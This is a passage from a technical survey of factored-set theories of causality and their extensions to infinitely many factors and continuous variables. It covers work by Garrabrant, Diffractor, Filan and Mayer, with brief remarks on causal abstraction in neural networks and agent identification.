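Neural networks suit causal abstraction unusually well, because researchers know every detail of the low-level model and can set any part of it to any value. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), an abstraction relation between a network and a model that people can understand could provide a "gold standard" of interpretability. Atticus Geiger and co-authors, whom Garrabrant and colleagues cite, applied causal abstraction to neural networks in papers from 2021 and 2023. (He is not the Dan Geiger who worked on D-separation.)

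Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks one group of neurons holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity of those neurons with their activity on 4, 5 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12. If such predictions hold for all permitted interventions, the proposed calculation is an abstraction of the network.

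*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this relation to define what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. Some neurons may correspond to no variable in the high-level model. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, use category theory to bring several definitions of causal abstraction under one framework. They discuss how the framework accommodates circuit analysis, which looks for the parts of a network that perform a task, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into simpler features. They also show that conclusions drawn by applying Pearl's rules for interventions to a high-level graph remain valid for the low-level graph, even with unobserved common causes.

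Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in applying their theory to neural networks but say they do not develop the idea. It faces two obstacles. First, if we take each pixel of an image as a factor, a neuron connected to every pixel usually has all of them in its history. Most neurons in a large network would then have the same history, so structural time could not order them. Second, the pixels of real images are not independent, so a useful model would need other factors, such as the position and lighting of each object, and someone would have to find them.

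Second, a factored space identifies variables by their values, not by how a system computes them. In the coin example, one machine might add the first two coins, store the sum and then add the third. Another might add all three in a single step. Z is the same function of the coins in both machines, so both have the same factored space. An interpretability researcher would want to know whether a machine stores the sum of the first two coins, and could test this by changing the stored value. To represent that test, the factored space would have to include outcomes in which the stored value differs from the true sum.

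### The further hopes of the 2024 paper

The 2024 paper proves that structural independence correctly describes independence across levels in any finite factored space. The theorem does not cover a gas whose particles have continuous energies, and the paper does not show how to find useful levels. Its concluding discussion goes well beyond these results.

One hope concerns systems that refer to themselves. Garrabrant and colleagues note that researchers have described some language models as thinking about their own thinking, so that high-level summaries of thoughts influence the detailed thoughts that follow. They suggest that such a system may have no separate levels, but they call this idea speculative.

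The coins give a minimal example if X stands for the first thoughts, Y for a summary of them and Z for a later thought that depends on the summary. There is no loop, because the summary has the same history as the first thoughts and comes strictly before the later thought. A summary that influenced the thoughts it summarised would be harder to represent, because every variable on a factored space must be a function of the factors. The modeller would first have to work out how the mutual influence settles.

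The other hope concerns agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance treats a system as acting on beliefs and goals when that is the best way to describe it. Garrabrant and colleagues think that a theory of causality across levels could help describe such systems, including those whose actions result from their model of the consequences.

The forum post on causal variables shows how much such a theory would have to supply. It examines *Discovering Agents*, a method for identifying agents in a system by intervening on its variables. Roughly, the method tests whether a decision responds to a change in the thing the agent supposedly values, even when that thing can no longer affect anything downstream. If the decision still responds, the agent values that thing at least partly for its own sake.

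The post objects that this method starts from variables that already correspond neatly to decisions and values. For a trained AI system, researchers instead have an enormous graph of elementary calculations. The post proposes that the high-level model should be an exact transformation of that graph, but it sets aside how to find one in practice. A factored space could contain the calculations, decisions and values together, but the 2024 paper does not say which functions of the factors would count as decisions or values.

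## Infinitely many outcomes or factors: the topological route

A factored space can have infinitely many outcomes even with few factors. If we count the calls that two offices receive in a day, each office's count is a factor with infinitely many possible values. A space can also have infinitely many factors, as in an endless series of coin tosses with one factor per toss.

With finitely many factors, every variable still has a history. There are finitely many sets of factors, so we can intersect the sufficient ones two at a time, and the hybrid argument shows that each intersection is sufficient. The 2021 proof of completeness does not carry over because its polynomials become infinite sums, so Garrabrant could only conjecture the theorem for this case.

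With infinitely many factors, a history may not exist. For example, take the question of whether an infinite sequence of coin tosses contains finitely many heads. The tosses from the hundredth onwards are enough to determine the answer, and so are those from the thousandth onwards. No toss belongs to every such set, so the intersection of these sets is empty, and the empty set does not determine the answer.

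### Two questions that are always independent

In his paper, Garrabrant states the endless coin-toss counterexample in terms of subsets of the natural numbers. The subset contains n exactly when toss n lands heads, so "did every toss land heads?" becomes "does the subset contain every number?", and "did every toss land tails?" becomes "is the subset empty?"

Let pₙ be the probability that toss n lands heads. In a factorizing distribution,

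P(all heads) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · …

P(all tails) = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · (1 − p₃) · …

The first product can be positive only if pₙ approaches 1 as n grows, and the second only if pₙ approaches 0. At least one of the products is therefore zero, so the two questions are independent in every factorizing distribution.

Yet each question's history is the full set of tosses. For example, if all tosses but one land heads, the remaining toss determines whether all of them did. The questions are therefore not structurally independent, and completeness fails.

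We can stop looking for "all heads" as soon as we see a tail, but Garrabrant says in Filan's interview that this does not count, because one must specify in advance which factors one will use.

The problem arises only with infinitely many tosses. In ten tosses of a fair coin, "all heads" and "all tails" each have probability 1/1,024. If they were independent, they would occur together about once in a million trials, but in fact they never do. This dependence shrinks as we add tosses and vanishes only in the limit.

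Garrabrant thought that the theorem might still hold if only certain variables were allowed. He noted that measurability, the usual requirement in probability theory, is not strict enough, because both questions in his example satisfy it.

### Three candidate definitions

Garrabrant considered three ways to define orthogonality, the 2021 name for structural independence, when there are infinitely many factors.

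- **Disjoint sets.** X and Y are orthogonal if we can find a set of factors that generates X and another that generates Y, with no factor in common. This does not require a smallest set. Structural time then has to be defined through orthogonality.
- **Intersection.** The history of X is the intersection of all the sets that generate X, even if the intersection does not generate X itself.
- **Merging.** X and Y are orthogonal if we can merge the factors into finitely many blocks, treat each block as a single factor, and find that X and Y are orthogonal in the resulting space. If we condition on Z, the same blocks must work for every value of Z.

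To compare them, suppose someone also picks a whole number N at random, independently of the coins, and reveals the first N tosses. The table shows the result of applying each definition to four pairs.

| Pair | Disjoint sets | Intersection | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All heads?" and "all tails?" | dependent | dependent | dependent |
| "Finitely many heads?" and itself | dependent | orthogonal | dependent |
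| "Finitely many heads?" and the revealed tosses, given N | orthogonal | orthogonal | dependent |
| "Finitely many heads?" and the pair of N and the revealed tosses | dependent | orthogonal | dependent |

All four pairs are independent in every factorizing distribution. For the last three, this follows from Kolmogorov's zero–one law, which says that if the tosses are independent, any event that no finite number of tosses can affect has probability 0 or 1. Such an event is independent of everything, including itself. Under each of the three definitions, at least one of these pairs is dependent, so completeness fails for all three.

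The disjoint-sets definition also violates the contraction axiom. "Finitely many heads?" is orthogonal to N, and it is orthogonal to the revealed tosses given N, because for any particular N the later tosses determine the answer. Contraction would then make it orthogonal to N and the revealed tosses together. It isn't, because every toss is revealed for some value of N, which leaves no tosses to determine the answer. Merging avoids this violation because the same division into finitely many blocks must work for every N, and once N is large enough the revealed tosses include one from every block.

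The intersection definition agrees with the zero–one law on the last three pairs. Garrabrant wrote in the paper that this might be a feature, but said in the interview that he disliked the definition because many properties of histories would no longer hold.

Weak union is one of the properties that fail. Let W record whether the answer to "finitely many heads?" matches the first toss, counting heads as yes. The answer has an empty history, so it is orthogonal to the pair of W and the first toss. Weak union would then make it orthogonal to the first toss given W. But given W, the first toss determines the answer, and both have the history {1}, so they are not orthogonal.

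Garrabrant preferred merging because he conjectured that it can satisfy all the graphoid axioms except intersection, and that the other two definitions cannot. The two examples above confirm the second part of this conjecture.

### Countable sets

A set is countable if one can list all its elements, even if the list never ends. For example, the possible pairs of call counts for two offices form a countable set. Even if each factor had only two values, infinitely many factors would produce too many outcomes to list, so a countable set can have only finitely many factors.

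Daniel Filan extended all of Garrabrant's results to countable sets, including both halves of the fundamental theorem. Completeness was the harder half, and Alex Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) contributed several essential pieces of its proof. The source for this work is Diffractor's post *Countably Factored Spaces*, which reports it without the proof.

According to the post, the polynomials become power series, which have countably many terms but only finitely many symbols in each term. For example, if aₖ and bₖ stand for k calls to the first and second office, the event that both offices receive the same number of calls has the infinite series a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + ….

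Filan's version leaves out uncountable sets, such as the set of points in a square, where both coordinates vary continuously. Mayer's 2023 theorem covers these sets when there are finitely many factors.

### Countably factored spaces

Diffractor allows infinitely many factors but restricts the outcomes, the variables and the conditions.

The set of outcomes must be a compact metrizable space. A space is metrizable if some measure of distance describes which points are close together. A metrizable space is compact if every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact, and so is the set of infinite toss sequences if two sequences count as close when they first differ at a late toss. The whole numbers are not compact, because no subsequence of 1, 2, 3, … converges, so the two-office example fits only if we add a point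 at infinity.

Variables must have a Hausdorff quotient. A variable sorts the outcomes into groups, one for each value, and the quotient is the space we get by treating each group as a single point. It is Hausdorff if we can surround any two different points with open sets that do not overlap. (A set is open if, for each of its points, it also contains all points close enough to that one.) On a compact metrizable space, having a Hausdorff quotient is equivalent to being a continuous function into another such space. So when a sequence of outcomes converges, the variable's values must converge to its value at the limit.

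An event we condition on must be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its outcomes. A closed subset of a compact metrizable space is also compact and metrizable, so the theory applies within it too. Setting an allowed variable to one of its values always gives a closed event. The event "at least one toss lands heads" is not closed, because the outcomes whose only head is at toss n converge, as n grows, to the outcome with no heads.

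These requirements also limit the possible factorizations. Diffractor shows that the factors must reproduce the outcomes and preserve convergence, so that a sequence of outcomes converges exactly when each of its coordinates does. The interval from 0 to 1 has many factorizations as a set, but only the trivial one as a topological space. This is because removing an interior point disconnects the interval, while removing a point from a product of two connected spaces, each with more than one point, never disconnects the product.

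At most countably many factors can have more than one value. In a product, for any outcome s and any distance, there is a finite set of factors such that every outcome with values close enough to those of s on these factors is within that distance of s. The finite sets for distances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on together contain only countably many factors. If uncountably many factors had more than one value, we could change the value of s on one outside all these sets and get a different outcome at distance zero from s, which is impossible.

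A reader of the post pointed out that countably many factors are still enough for something like continuous time. Suppose there is one coin for every rational number, and the state at time t consists of all coins labelled t or less. Then between any two times there is a third whose state comes strictly after the earlier state and strictly before the later one. This partly achieves the use in physics that Garrabrant hoped for, although the theory doesn't allow a separate factor for every real-valued moment.

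### Why the history exists

Diffractor shows that a variable X has a smallest generating set, even given a closed condition C, by adding a limit argument to the proof for the finite case.

1. If two sets of factors generate X given C, so does their intersection. The finite proof applies unchanged.
2. Suppose that each of the sets J₁ ⊇ J₂ ⊇ J₃ ⊇ … generates X given C, and let J be their intersection. Take any outcomes s and t in C. For each n, build a hybrid that copies s on Jₙ and t on the other factors. Every hybrid lies in C and gives X the same value as s.
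3. The hybrids converge to the one that copies s on J and t elsewhere. A factor in J always copies s, and any other factor eventually drops out of the sets Jₙ and copies t from then on. The outcomes in C that give X the same value as s form a closed set, so the limit belongs to it. Hence J generates X given C.
4. For each factor outside the intersection of all the generating sets, choose a generating set that omits it. There are only countably many factors, so we can list the chosen sets and intersect them one after another. By the previous steps, the final intersection generates X given C, and it is the smallest set that does.

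The argument fails for "finitely many heads?" because the answer is not continuous. Let s be all tails, t all heads, and Jₙ the set of tosses after the n-th. The n-th hybrid is n heads followed by all tails, so the answer is yes for every hybrid. The hybrids converge to t, where the answer is no.

Diffractor regards the theory as closest to Garrabrant's intersection definition. The intersection now always generates the variable, so a variable orthogonal to itself must be constant. The axioms Garrabrant proved for finite sets hold again, though one lemma needed a new proof because the old proof used variables that are no longer allowed.

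### From orthogonality to independence

Diffractor proved soundness much as in the finite case, by splitting the event Z = z into a product. If X and Y are orthogonal given Z, then every factorizing distribution satisfies

P(x, y, z) · P(z) = P(x, z) · P(y, z).

The equation is less informative here than in a finite space. Suppose two particles have energies between 0 and 1, Y is the mean of the two energies, and a thermometer reading is Y plus bounded noise. The energies and the reading are orthogonal given Y. But if the energies vary continuously, every value of Y has probability zero, so the equation reduces to 0 = 0. Diffractor would have preferred a result about conditional probabilities, which are still meaningful in such cases.

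A counterexample that Mayer built for a different purpose rules out such a result in general. It has two factors and a variable Z that meets Diffractor's requirements. In the relevant region, each value of Z leaves two possible values for each factor, and all four combinations are possible, so the factors are orthogonal given Z. But under the uniform distribution, for one choice of parameters, three of the combinations have conditional probability 4/15 and the fourth has 3/15, so the factors are dependent given Z.

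For the converse, that independence implies orthogonality, Diffractor replaced the polynomials with the events themselves. Any closed event splits into irreducible pieces, one for each block of factors. X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when, for all values x, y and z, the events "X = x and Z = z" and "Y = y and Z = z" together have the same pieces as the events "Z = z" and "X = x, Y = y and Z = z" together.

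For example, let z be the event that exactly one of the first two coins lands heads, x the event that the first coin lands heads, and y the event that the third coin lands heads. Both collections contain {HT, TH} for the first two coins, {H} for the first, {T} for the second, and {H, T} and {H} for the third.

The finite proof uses polynomials to get from equal probabilities to equal pieces. Diffractor found no substitute for this step in the infinite case, but thought the converse fairly plausible.

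### What the restriction rules out

The continuity requirement removes Garrabrant's counterexample. The sequences with a single head, at toss 1, at toss 2, and so on, converge to the sequence of all tails. The answer to "Did every toss land tails?" is no for each of these sequences but yes for their limit, so the question is not an allowed variable. "Did every toss land heads?" is ruled out for the same reason.

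More detailed versions of the two questions are allowed. Let F be the number of the first toss that lands heads, or infinity if none does, and let G be the same for tails. Both are continuous, and both depend on every toss. They also depend on each other in ordinary distributions, since exactly one of them always equals 1. So the theory correctly classifies F and G as dependent, but it excludes the coarser question of whether F is infinite. Garrabrant wanted to consider every variable that can be defined on a set of outcomes, but in this theory even a simple function of an allowed variable may not be allowed.

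On toss sequences, a variable with finitely many values is continuous only if finitely many tosses determine its value. The finite theorem therefore gives soundness and completeness for these continuous variables. Mayer's *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* describes a similar restriction, to variables with finite histories, as the easiest extension to infinitely many factors, but notes that it does not allow for continuous time.

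Requiring variables to be continuous excludes much more when the underlying quantities are continuous. Let x be a number between 0 and 1. The variable recording whether x is at least 1/2 is discontinuous, because its value is "no" at 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, … but "yes" at their limit, 1/2. No other threshold works either, because the interval is connected, and a connected space has no continuous map onto two separate points. On an interval, or any product of intervals, every continuous variable with finitely many values is constant. This excludes a thermostat's on/off state and a thermometer reading rounded to the nearest degree. One can still condition on "x is at least 1/2", which is a closed event, but not on "x is less than 1/2", which is not closed.

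A modeller can partly avoid this by replacing the interval with the set of infinite binary expansions and treating the whole expansion as one factor. The number x is a continuous function of its expansion, and "the first digit is 1" is an allowed variable. It agrees with "x is at least 1/2" except at the expansion 0.0111…, which is another way of writing 1/2. Diffractor mentions the more general fact that every compact metric space is a quotient of the space of infinite bit strings. But the binary encoding only allows thresholds with a finite binary expansion. A threshold of 1/3 would need a different encoding, so the modeller has to choose the thresholds in advance.

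Unbounded quantities, such as normally distributed noise, cause a further difficulty because they range over the real line, which is not compact. Adding points at plus and minus infinity makes the line compact, but addition is then no longer continuous, because plus infinity and minus infinity have no sensible sum. Models that add normal noise to a signal therefore do not fit. Mayer later developed a theory that includes both thresholds and normal noise, and proved both directions of the theorem for any number of factors, by fixing in advance which events have probability zero.

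## Continuous variables: the measure-theoretic route

In a finite space, we compute a variable's history separately for each value of the conditioning variable. This does not work when the conditioning variable is continuous, because each of its values has probability zero.

Suppose the temperatures of two rooms, U₁ and U₂, vary independently between 15 and 25 °C. A sensor measures their mean Y with an error U₃ of at most one degree in either direction, and a thermostat T switches the heating on if the reading is below 20. We want to know whether T is independent of U₁ given Y. For a single value such as Y = 20, the usual formula for conditional probability divides zero by zero.

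Probability theory avoids the division by treating the probability of an event A given Y as a function of Y. The integral of this function over any range of Y, weighted by the probability of Y, must equal the probability that A occurs and Y lies in that range. Changing the function at Y = 20 alone does not affect any of these integrals, so its value there is arbitrary. Only statements about almost all values of Y (all except possibly a set with probability zero) have a definite meaning.

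Histories without a condition do not have this problem, and *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* had already extended them to measurable spaces. In an undated comment on LessWrong, Mayer wrote that his work on the infinite setting was almost finished "except for conditional orthogonality for uncountable sets". He also wrote that uncountable variables are desirable because one may want to infer that two real-valued quantities are identical if their data points all lie almost on the diagonal.

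### A reference measure and random index sets

Mayer (2024) starts from a family of factors and a distribution P that makes them independent. P is the reference measure, which determines which events count as having probability zero. The theory covers all allowed distributions, meaning every factorizing distribution Q that also gives all those events probability zero. If P spreads U₁ evenly between 15 and 25 °C, an allowed distribution can favour some temperatures in that range and exclude others, but it cannot give positive probability to exactly 20 °C or to temperatures above 25 °C.

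A random index set is a function that assigns a set of factors to each outcome. The finite theory already contains such functions. With the three coins, for example, the history of U₁ given the sum S is {1, 2} when S is 1 and empty when S is 0 or 2. Taken together as one function of S, these histories form a random index set. Mayer defines the whole function at once, up to events of probability zero, instead of assembling it value by value.

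In the heating example, the history of T given Y varies with Y. Below 19 °C the heating is on regardless of the sensor's error, and above 21 °C it is off, so in both cases the history is empty. Between 19 and 21 °C the error can determine whether the heating is on, so the history is {3}. At exactly 19 or 21 °C we may choose either set, because those values have probability zero.

The mean depends on both rooms, so the history of U₁ given Y is {1, 2} for almost all values of Y. This history never overlaps with the history of T, so U₁ and T are structurally independent given Y. Diffractor wanted this kind of result about conditional probabilities but could not get it. The result also applies to a threshold, which Diffractor's continuity requirement rules out.

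### Disintegration as conditional independence

In a finite space, J disintegrates C exactly when the factors in J stay independent of the others given C. Mayer uses this property as the definition. A random index set J disintegrates Z if J depends only on Z and, under P, the factors in J are independent of the remaining factors given Z.

Checking independence in one distribution is enough, by Lemma 5.3 of the 2024 paper, even though structural independence concerns every allowed distribution. When Mayer first defined conditional histories for continuous variables, on 5 October 2023, he required independence in every factorizing distribution with the given null sets (the sets of probability zero). He had found by 12 November that one distribution was enough.

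The reason is that changing the distributions of independent factors multiplies the probabilities by separate weights. For each factor, let its density measure how much more weight Q gives to a value than P does. The density of a whole outcome is the product of the densities of its coordinates. Once we know Z, we also know J, so we can split this product into a part q_J for the factors in J and a part q_rest for the others. If the event A concerns only the factors in J and the event B only the others, then

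Q(A and B | Z) = (E[1_A · q_J | Z] / E[q_J | Z]) · (E[1_B · q_rest | Z] / E[q_rest | Z]).

Here E is the average under P, and 1_A equals 1 if A occurs and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is Q(A | Z) · Q(B | Z), so the two groups are also independent given Z under Q. A modeller can therefore check disintegration with whichever distribution makes the calculation easiest, as long as it has the same null sets as P.

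### When rectangles are not enough

Mayer's first post on the subject, on 2 October 2023, gave a counterexample to the simpler approach of keeping the finite test and asking whether almost every value of Z leaves a product of possibilities. His paper contains a version of the counterexample with two parameters, α and β.

To build such an example, let each of two factors be uniformly distributed over a low range, from 0 to 1, and a high range that starts at 2. Z groups each pair of low values (a, b) with three other outcomes: (2 + a + αb, b), (a, 2 + b + βa), and (2 + a + αb, 2 + b + βa). Some outcomes fall outside all such groups, but Z identifies each of those exactly, so they can be ignored.

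When α = β = 1/4, a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, the high values are 2.6 and 2.9, and the group is the rectangle {0.4, 2.6} × {0.8, 2.9}. Each value of the first factor can therefore occur with each value of the second. In a finite space, this would make the factors independent given Z.

To find the conditional probabilities here, we start from a small square around the point (0.4, 0.8) and let it shrink. Z groups the points of this square with those of three other patches. Under a uniform distribution, the probability of each patch is proportional to its area. Two of the patches are copies of the square, each slanted in one direction, which does not change the area. The patch where both factors are high is slanted in both directions, which reduces its area to 1 − αβ = 15/16 of the original.

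| First factor | Second factor | Relative area | Probability given Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 16/63 |
| 0.4 | 2.9 | 1 | 16/63 |
| 2.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 16/63 |
| 2.6 | 2.9 | 15/16 | 15/63 |

Each factor is low with probability 32/63, or about 0.508. Both are low with probability 16/63, or about 0.254, but if they were independent given Z, this would be (32/63)², or about 0.258. With general parameters, each factor is low with probability 2/(4 − αβ) and both are low with probability 1/(4 − αβ), so the factors are independent given Z only if αβ = 0.

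The difference is small, but no other choice of densities removes it. Independence requires the probability that both factors are low, times the probability that both are high, to equal the product of the other two probabilities in the table. The ratio of the first product to the second is instead 15/16 for any positive densities, because each density appears once in each product and cancels. The dependence comes entirely from the unequal stretching of area. With the uniform distribution as reference measure, the history of the first factor given Z is therefore {1, 2} for these groups.

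The October 2023 version uses curved functions instead of slanted squares, so that every outcome belongs to a group of four. At the centre of the low square, it gives the same probabilities as the table.

A different reference measure can change the history. Suppose P puts all its probability on the four outcomes in the table, with each factor equally likely to be low or high. Each outcome now has positive probability, and area no longer enters the calculation. The factors are independent given Z, as in any finite space, and the history of the first factor is {1}. The factors and Z have not changed, so the possible outcomes given a value of Z do not by themselves determine the history. Mayer's example of this gives two values for one history, the empty set and {1}. The correct value is {1}, because the first factor can still take two values given Z, and a variable with an empty history would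 be constant.

### Why a smallest set exists

A random index set J generates X given Z if J disintegrates Z and the factors in J, together with Z, almost surely determine X. The history H(X | Z) is the smallest such J. As in the finite theory, one must show that a smallest such J exists, and this takes three steps.

If J and K both generate X, so does their intersection. The finite proof builds a hybrid of two outcomes, but we cannot rely on that with continuous variables because the hybrids may all lie in a set of probability zero. Instead, we sort the factors into four groups: those in both J and K, those only in J, those only in K, and those in neither. Since J disintegrates Z, the first two groups are independent of the last two given Z. Since K disintegrates Z, the first and third are independent of the second and fourth given Z. Together, these statements make all four groups independent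 given Z, so J ∩ K disintegrates Z.

Z and the shared factors also determine X. Once we know them, X is a function of the factors only in J and also a function of the factors only in K. These two groups are independent, so X is independent of itself and must therefore be constant.

In the second step, J₁ ⊇ J₂ ⊇ J₃ ⊇ … are random index sets that all generate X, and J is their intersection. Given Z and the factors in J, X is independent of the factors outside Jₙ, for every n. As n grows, the factors outside Jₙ eventually include every factor outside J. X is therefore independent of all of them together and so, again, of itself. Kolmogorov's zero–one law has the same proof. If X is the answer to "does the sequence contain finitely many heads?", we can take Jₙ to be the tosses after the n-th, and then J is empty. The argument shows that X is almost surely constant, so an empty history is correct.

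The last step is to combine all the sets that generate X, of which there may be uncountably many. Simply intersecting them fails. If J generates X and z is a value of Z with probability zero, then J still generates X after we remove all its factors at z. When Z is continuous, we can do this for each value separately, so the intersection of all generating sets is empty everywhere, whatever X is.

Mayer therefore takes an intersection that ignores null sets. For each factor i, consider the events "i belongs to J", one for each J that generates X. Some countable collection of these events has an intersection with the lowest possible probability. To find it, we take for each n a countable collection whose intersection has probability within 1/n of the lowest possible value, and combine these collections. Intersecting with any further event of this kind then removes at most a null set. With countably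 many factors, we do this for each factor and intersect all the selected sets J. By the first two steps, the result generates X, and it is contained in every other generating set except on events of probability zero. We must fix which events have probability zero beforehand for the result to be well defined.

### The general theorem and irrelevant factors

By Mayer's general theorem, X and Y are independent given Z in every allowed distribution if and only if H(X | Z) and H(Y | Z) are almost surely disjoint. Given Lemma 5.3, disjoint histories imply independence by the same argument as in the finite case.

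For the other direction, Mayer defines a factor as irrelevant to X given Z if changing the factor's distribution never changes the probabilities of X given Z. Like the history, the set of irrelevant factors can depend on the value of Z.

In the example with the slanted squares, the second factor is relevant to the first. When both factors are uniformly distributed, the probability that the first factor is low given Z is 32/63, or about 0.508. As high values of the second factor become rarer, this probability falls towards 1/2. As low values become rarer instead, it rises towards 16/31, or about 0.516. If the reference measure is concentrated on the four outcomes, the probability does not depend on the second factor.

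Mayer proves that the irrelevant factors are exactly those outside the history. A factor outside the history is irrelevant because its density belongs to q_rest, which cancels when we calculate the probability of X given Z.

The finite proof of the converse moves almost all the probability onto a single combination of values. This does not work for a continuous factor, because no single value has positive probability in any allowed distribution. Instead, we can restrict factor i to any set F of values that has positive probability. The restricted distribution is also allowed, and it differs from the original only in factor i. Under it, the probability of an event A given Z equals the original probability of A given Z and Uᵢ ∈ F. If factor i is irrelevant to A, this equals the original probability of A given Z. This holds for every such F, so A is independent of Uᵢ given Z.

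From here the proof can follow the finite one to show that the relevant factors generate X, so the history cannot contain any others.

If X and Y are independent given Z in every allowed distribution, the averaging argument from the finite proof, applied to almost every value of Z, shows that changing one factor cannot alter the probabilities of both X and Y. Each factor is therefore irrelevant to X or to Y, so their histories do not overlap. Mayer's post of 12 November 2023 already used this idea for finitely many factors. He described its core as a mathematical statement that the history shows which factors an event's conditional probability depends on, and when.

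According to the same post, the main obstacle to allowing infinitely many factors is that factorizing distributions then usually differ in which events have probability zero. Suppose P makes every toss in an endless series fair, while Q gives each toss a 51 per cent chance of heads. The long-run share of heads is almost surely 50 per cent under P and 51 per cent under Q, so each distribution gives probability zero to an event that has probability one under the other.

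The 2024 theory excludes any such distribution that conflicts with the reference measure. An appendix uses a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani to determine which distributions are allowed. Suppose every toss is fair under the reference measure P, and toss n lands heads with probability ½ + εₙ under Q. Then Q is allowed exactly when the sum of all the εₙ² is finite. Deviations of 1/(4n) satisfy this condition, but deviations of 1/(4√n) do not, although they also shrink to zero. With infinitely many factors, the 2024 theorem therefore covers a much narrower class of distributions than "every factorizing distribution" suggests. The same restriction deals with Garrabrant's questions about all heads and all tails, because under any reference measure the answer to at least one of them is almost surely "no" and has an empty history.

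Even if the histories of X and Y overlap, an allowed distribution can make X and Y independent given Z by coincidence. Mayer shows that such coincidences are rare, as in the finite theory. Since the set of distributions on a continuous factor has no natural volume, "rare" here means that a change to the distribution that shifts no event's probability by much can destroy the independence.

In November 2023 Mayer guessed that the same would hold for causal graphs over general measurable variables, which was an open question as far as he knew. A year later, *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* proved a result of this kind, the theorem mentioned earlier that faithful distributions are open and dense. Unfaithful distributions are therefore nowhere dense, which is a weaker guarantee than zero volume. On a line, for example, a nowhere dense set can still take up half the length of an interval,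 so the result does not show that a distribution chosen at random would be faithful with probability 1.

To compare the history with other rules for assigning random index sets, Mayer sets out four requirements and proves, in Theorem 7.16, that the history is the largest rule that meets them all. The theorem compares rules that assign a set to every choice of X and Z, so it is compatible with the history's definition as the smallest set that generates one particular X given one particular Z.

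### Unfinished extensions

Mayer's paper also describes several extensions, two of which include explicit conjectures. These conjectures appear to be still open. As of August 2026, Mayer's latest post on LessWrong was his announcement of the paper, which the site's topic page dates to 7 July 2025.

Conjecture 10.1.3 concerns a test for disintegration that uses only null sets. By Lemma 5.3, two reference measures with the same null sets always give the same histories, so the exact probabilities should be unnecessary. In a finite space they are, because we only have to count the possible combinations. In November 2023 Mayer was confident that he could derive a test without probabilities from the explicit form that the conditional probabilities must take. However, the obvious candidate gives the wrong answer in the rectangle counterexample. A correct test would have to account for both the shape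 of each group of outcomes and how neighbouring groups fit together. Without such a test, a modeller has to calculate conditional probabilities to find a history, instead of counting combinations as in a finite space.

Another extension would replace independent factors with conditional systems such as Markov chains, in which the distribution of each state depends on the previous state. Independent factors can already represent such a chain if each state is written as a function of the previous state and fresh, independent noise. But many functions produce the same chain, and they can differ in what they imply would have happened from another state, just as the potential outcomes R₀ and R₁ can depend on each other in ways that no data reveal. Starting from the conditional distributions would avoid choosing a function, but it would complicate the reference measure. If each state can lead only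 to its own small set of successors, the sets of next states with probability zero depend on the current state, so a single list of null sets is not enough.

Continuous time requires more than an infinite number of factors. Consider a particle that moves at random, with independent movements over separate periods. We can split an hour into 60 one-minute factors, 3,600 one-second factors, or even shorter ones, without ever reaching a smallest unit. Using one factor per instant does not help, because the movement during a single instant is zero. The history of the particle's position would have to be a stretch of time rather than a set of separate factors, so the index set would need a different mathematical form. The reference measure is also restrictive here. In Brownian motion, the standard model of such movement, even a slight change in intensity gives a distribution concentrated on paths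 that have probability zero under the original, because an observer could measure the intensity exactly from any stretch of the path.

The theorem also assumes that the factors can have any allowed distributions, but a modeller often knows more about them. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Then U₁ + U₂ and U₁ − U₂ are independent whatever that variance is, although both have the history {1, 2}. Under such a constraint, variables with disjoint histories are still independent, but variables with overlapping histories may also be independent under every permitted distribution. A theory of constraints would have to add these independences, which depend on details that a set of factors does not record, such as normality and equal variances.

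For this extension, Mayer cites work on hypergraphs, which can represent a system as a set of mechanisms that each produce some variables from others. In *Qualitative Mechanism Independence*, Richardson (2024) defines when a distribution is compatible with such mechanisms being independent. For the hypergraph of an ordinary causal graph, compatibility reduces to the usual conditional independences. The definition also covers functional dependencies and cycles, which d-separation does not handle.

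Conjecture 10.6.1 concerns a theory without a reference measure. Each distribution can serve as its own reference, so it already follows that X and Y are independent given Z in every factorizing distribution exactly when their histories are disjoint under every reference measure. But checking this condition requires infinitely many comparisons of histories instead of one.

Mayer showed in October 2023 that a single history for all distributions cannot be a smallest random index set. In the rectangle example, pick any value z and take the random index set that is {1} when Z = z and {1, 2} otherwise. This set generates the first factor under every factorizing distribution. If z has probability zero, the set's value at Z = z does not matter, and if z has positive probability, the finite calculation applies and the factors are independent given Z = z. A smallest set would have to lie inside the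 set for every z, so it could not contain the second factor anywhere. But without the second factor it fails to disintegrate Z under the uniform distribution. A theory without a reference measure would therefore need to define the history as something other than a smallest random index set.

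## Inferring causal direction from observed independences

Suppose two variables V₁ and V₂ are dependent, and we want to know which one causes the other. We cannot infer the direction from a causal graph over these two variables alone, because V₁ → V₂ and V₂ → V₁ both allow every joint distribution. Mayer shows that we can sometimes infer it using structural independence, if we also consider a third variable computed from V₁ and V₂.

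His Theorem 9.2 restates his general theorem for structural causal models. The model's equations stay fixed while the distributions of the noise terms vary, and disjoint histories again correspond exactly to the independences that hold for every choice of those distributions. These independences can involve any functions of the noise terms, whereas d-separation covers only the nodes of a graph.

Because the equations are fixed, the theorem also covers cancellations that a graph does not show, as in the earlier example of weighing a box. If V₂ = N − V₁, then V₁ + V₂ always equals the noise N, so it is independent of V₁.

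### From an independence to an order

In Example 9.3, Mayer infers causal direction from an observed independence. Two non-constant, real-valued variables V₁ and V₂ belong to an unknown structural causal model, and we observe that V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂. If the distribution is in general position, this independence is structural. Mayer concludes that V₁ is an ancestor of V₂, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from one to the other. If the model has no other variables, V₁ is a parent of V₂.

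The proof first compares histories (Lemma 9.5). Let Z = V₁ + V₂.

1. V₁ and Z are structurally independent, so H(V₁) and H(Z) have no factor in common.
2. V₁ = Z − V₂, so every factor in H(V₁) is in H(Z) or H(V₂).
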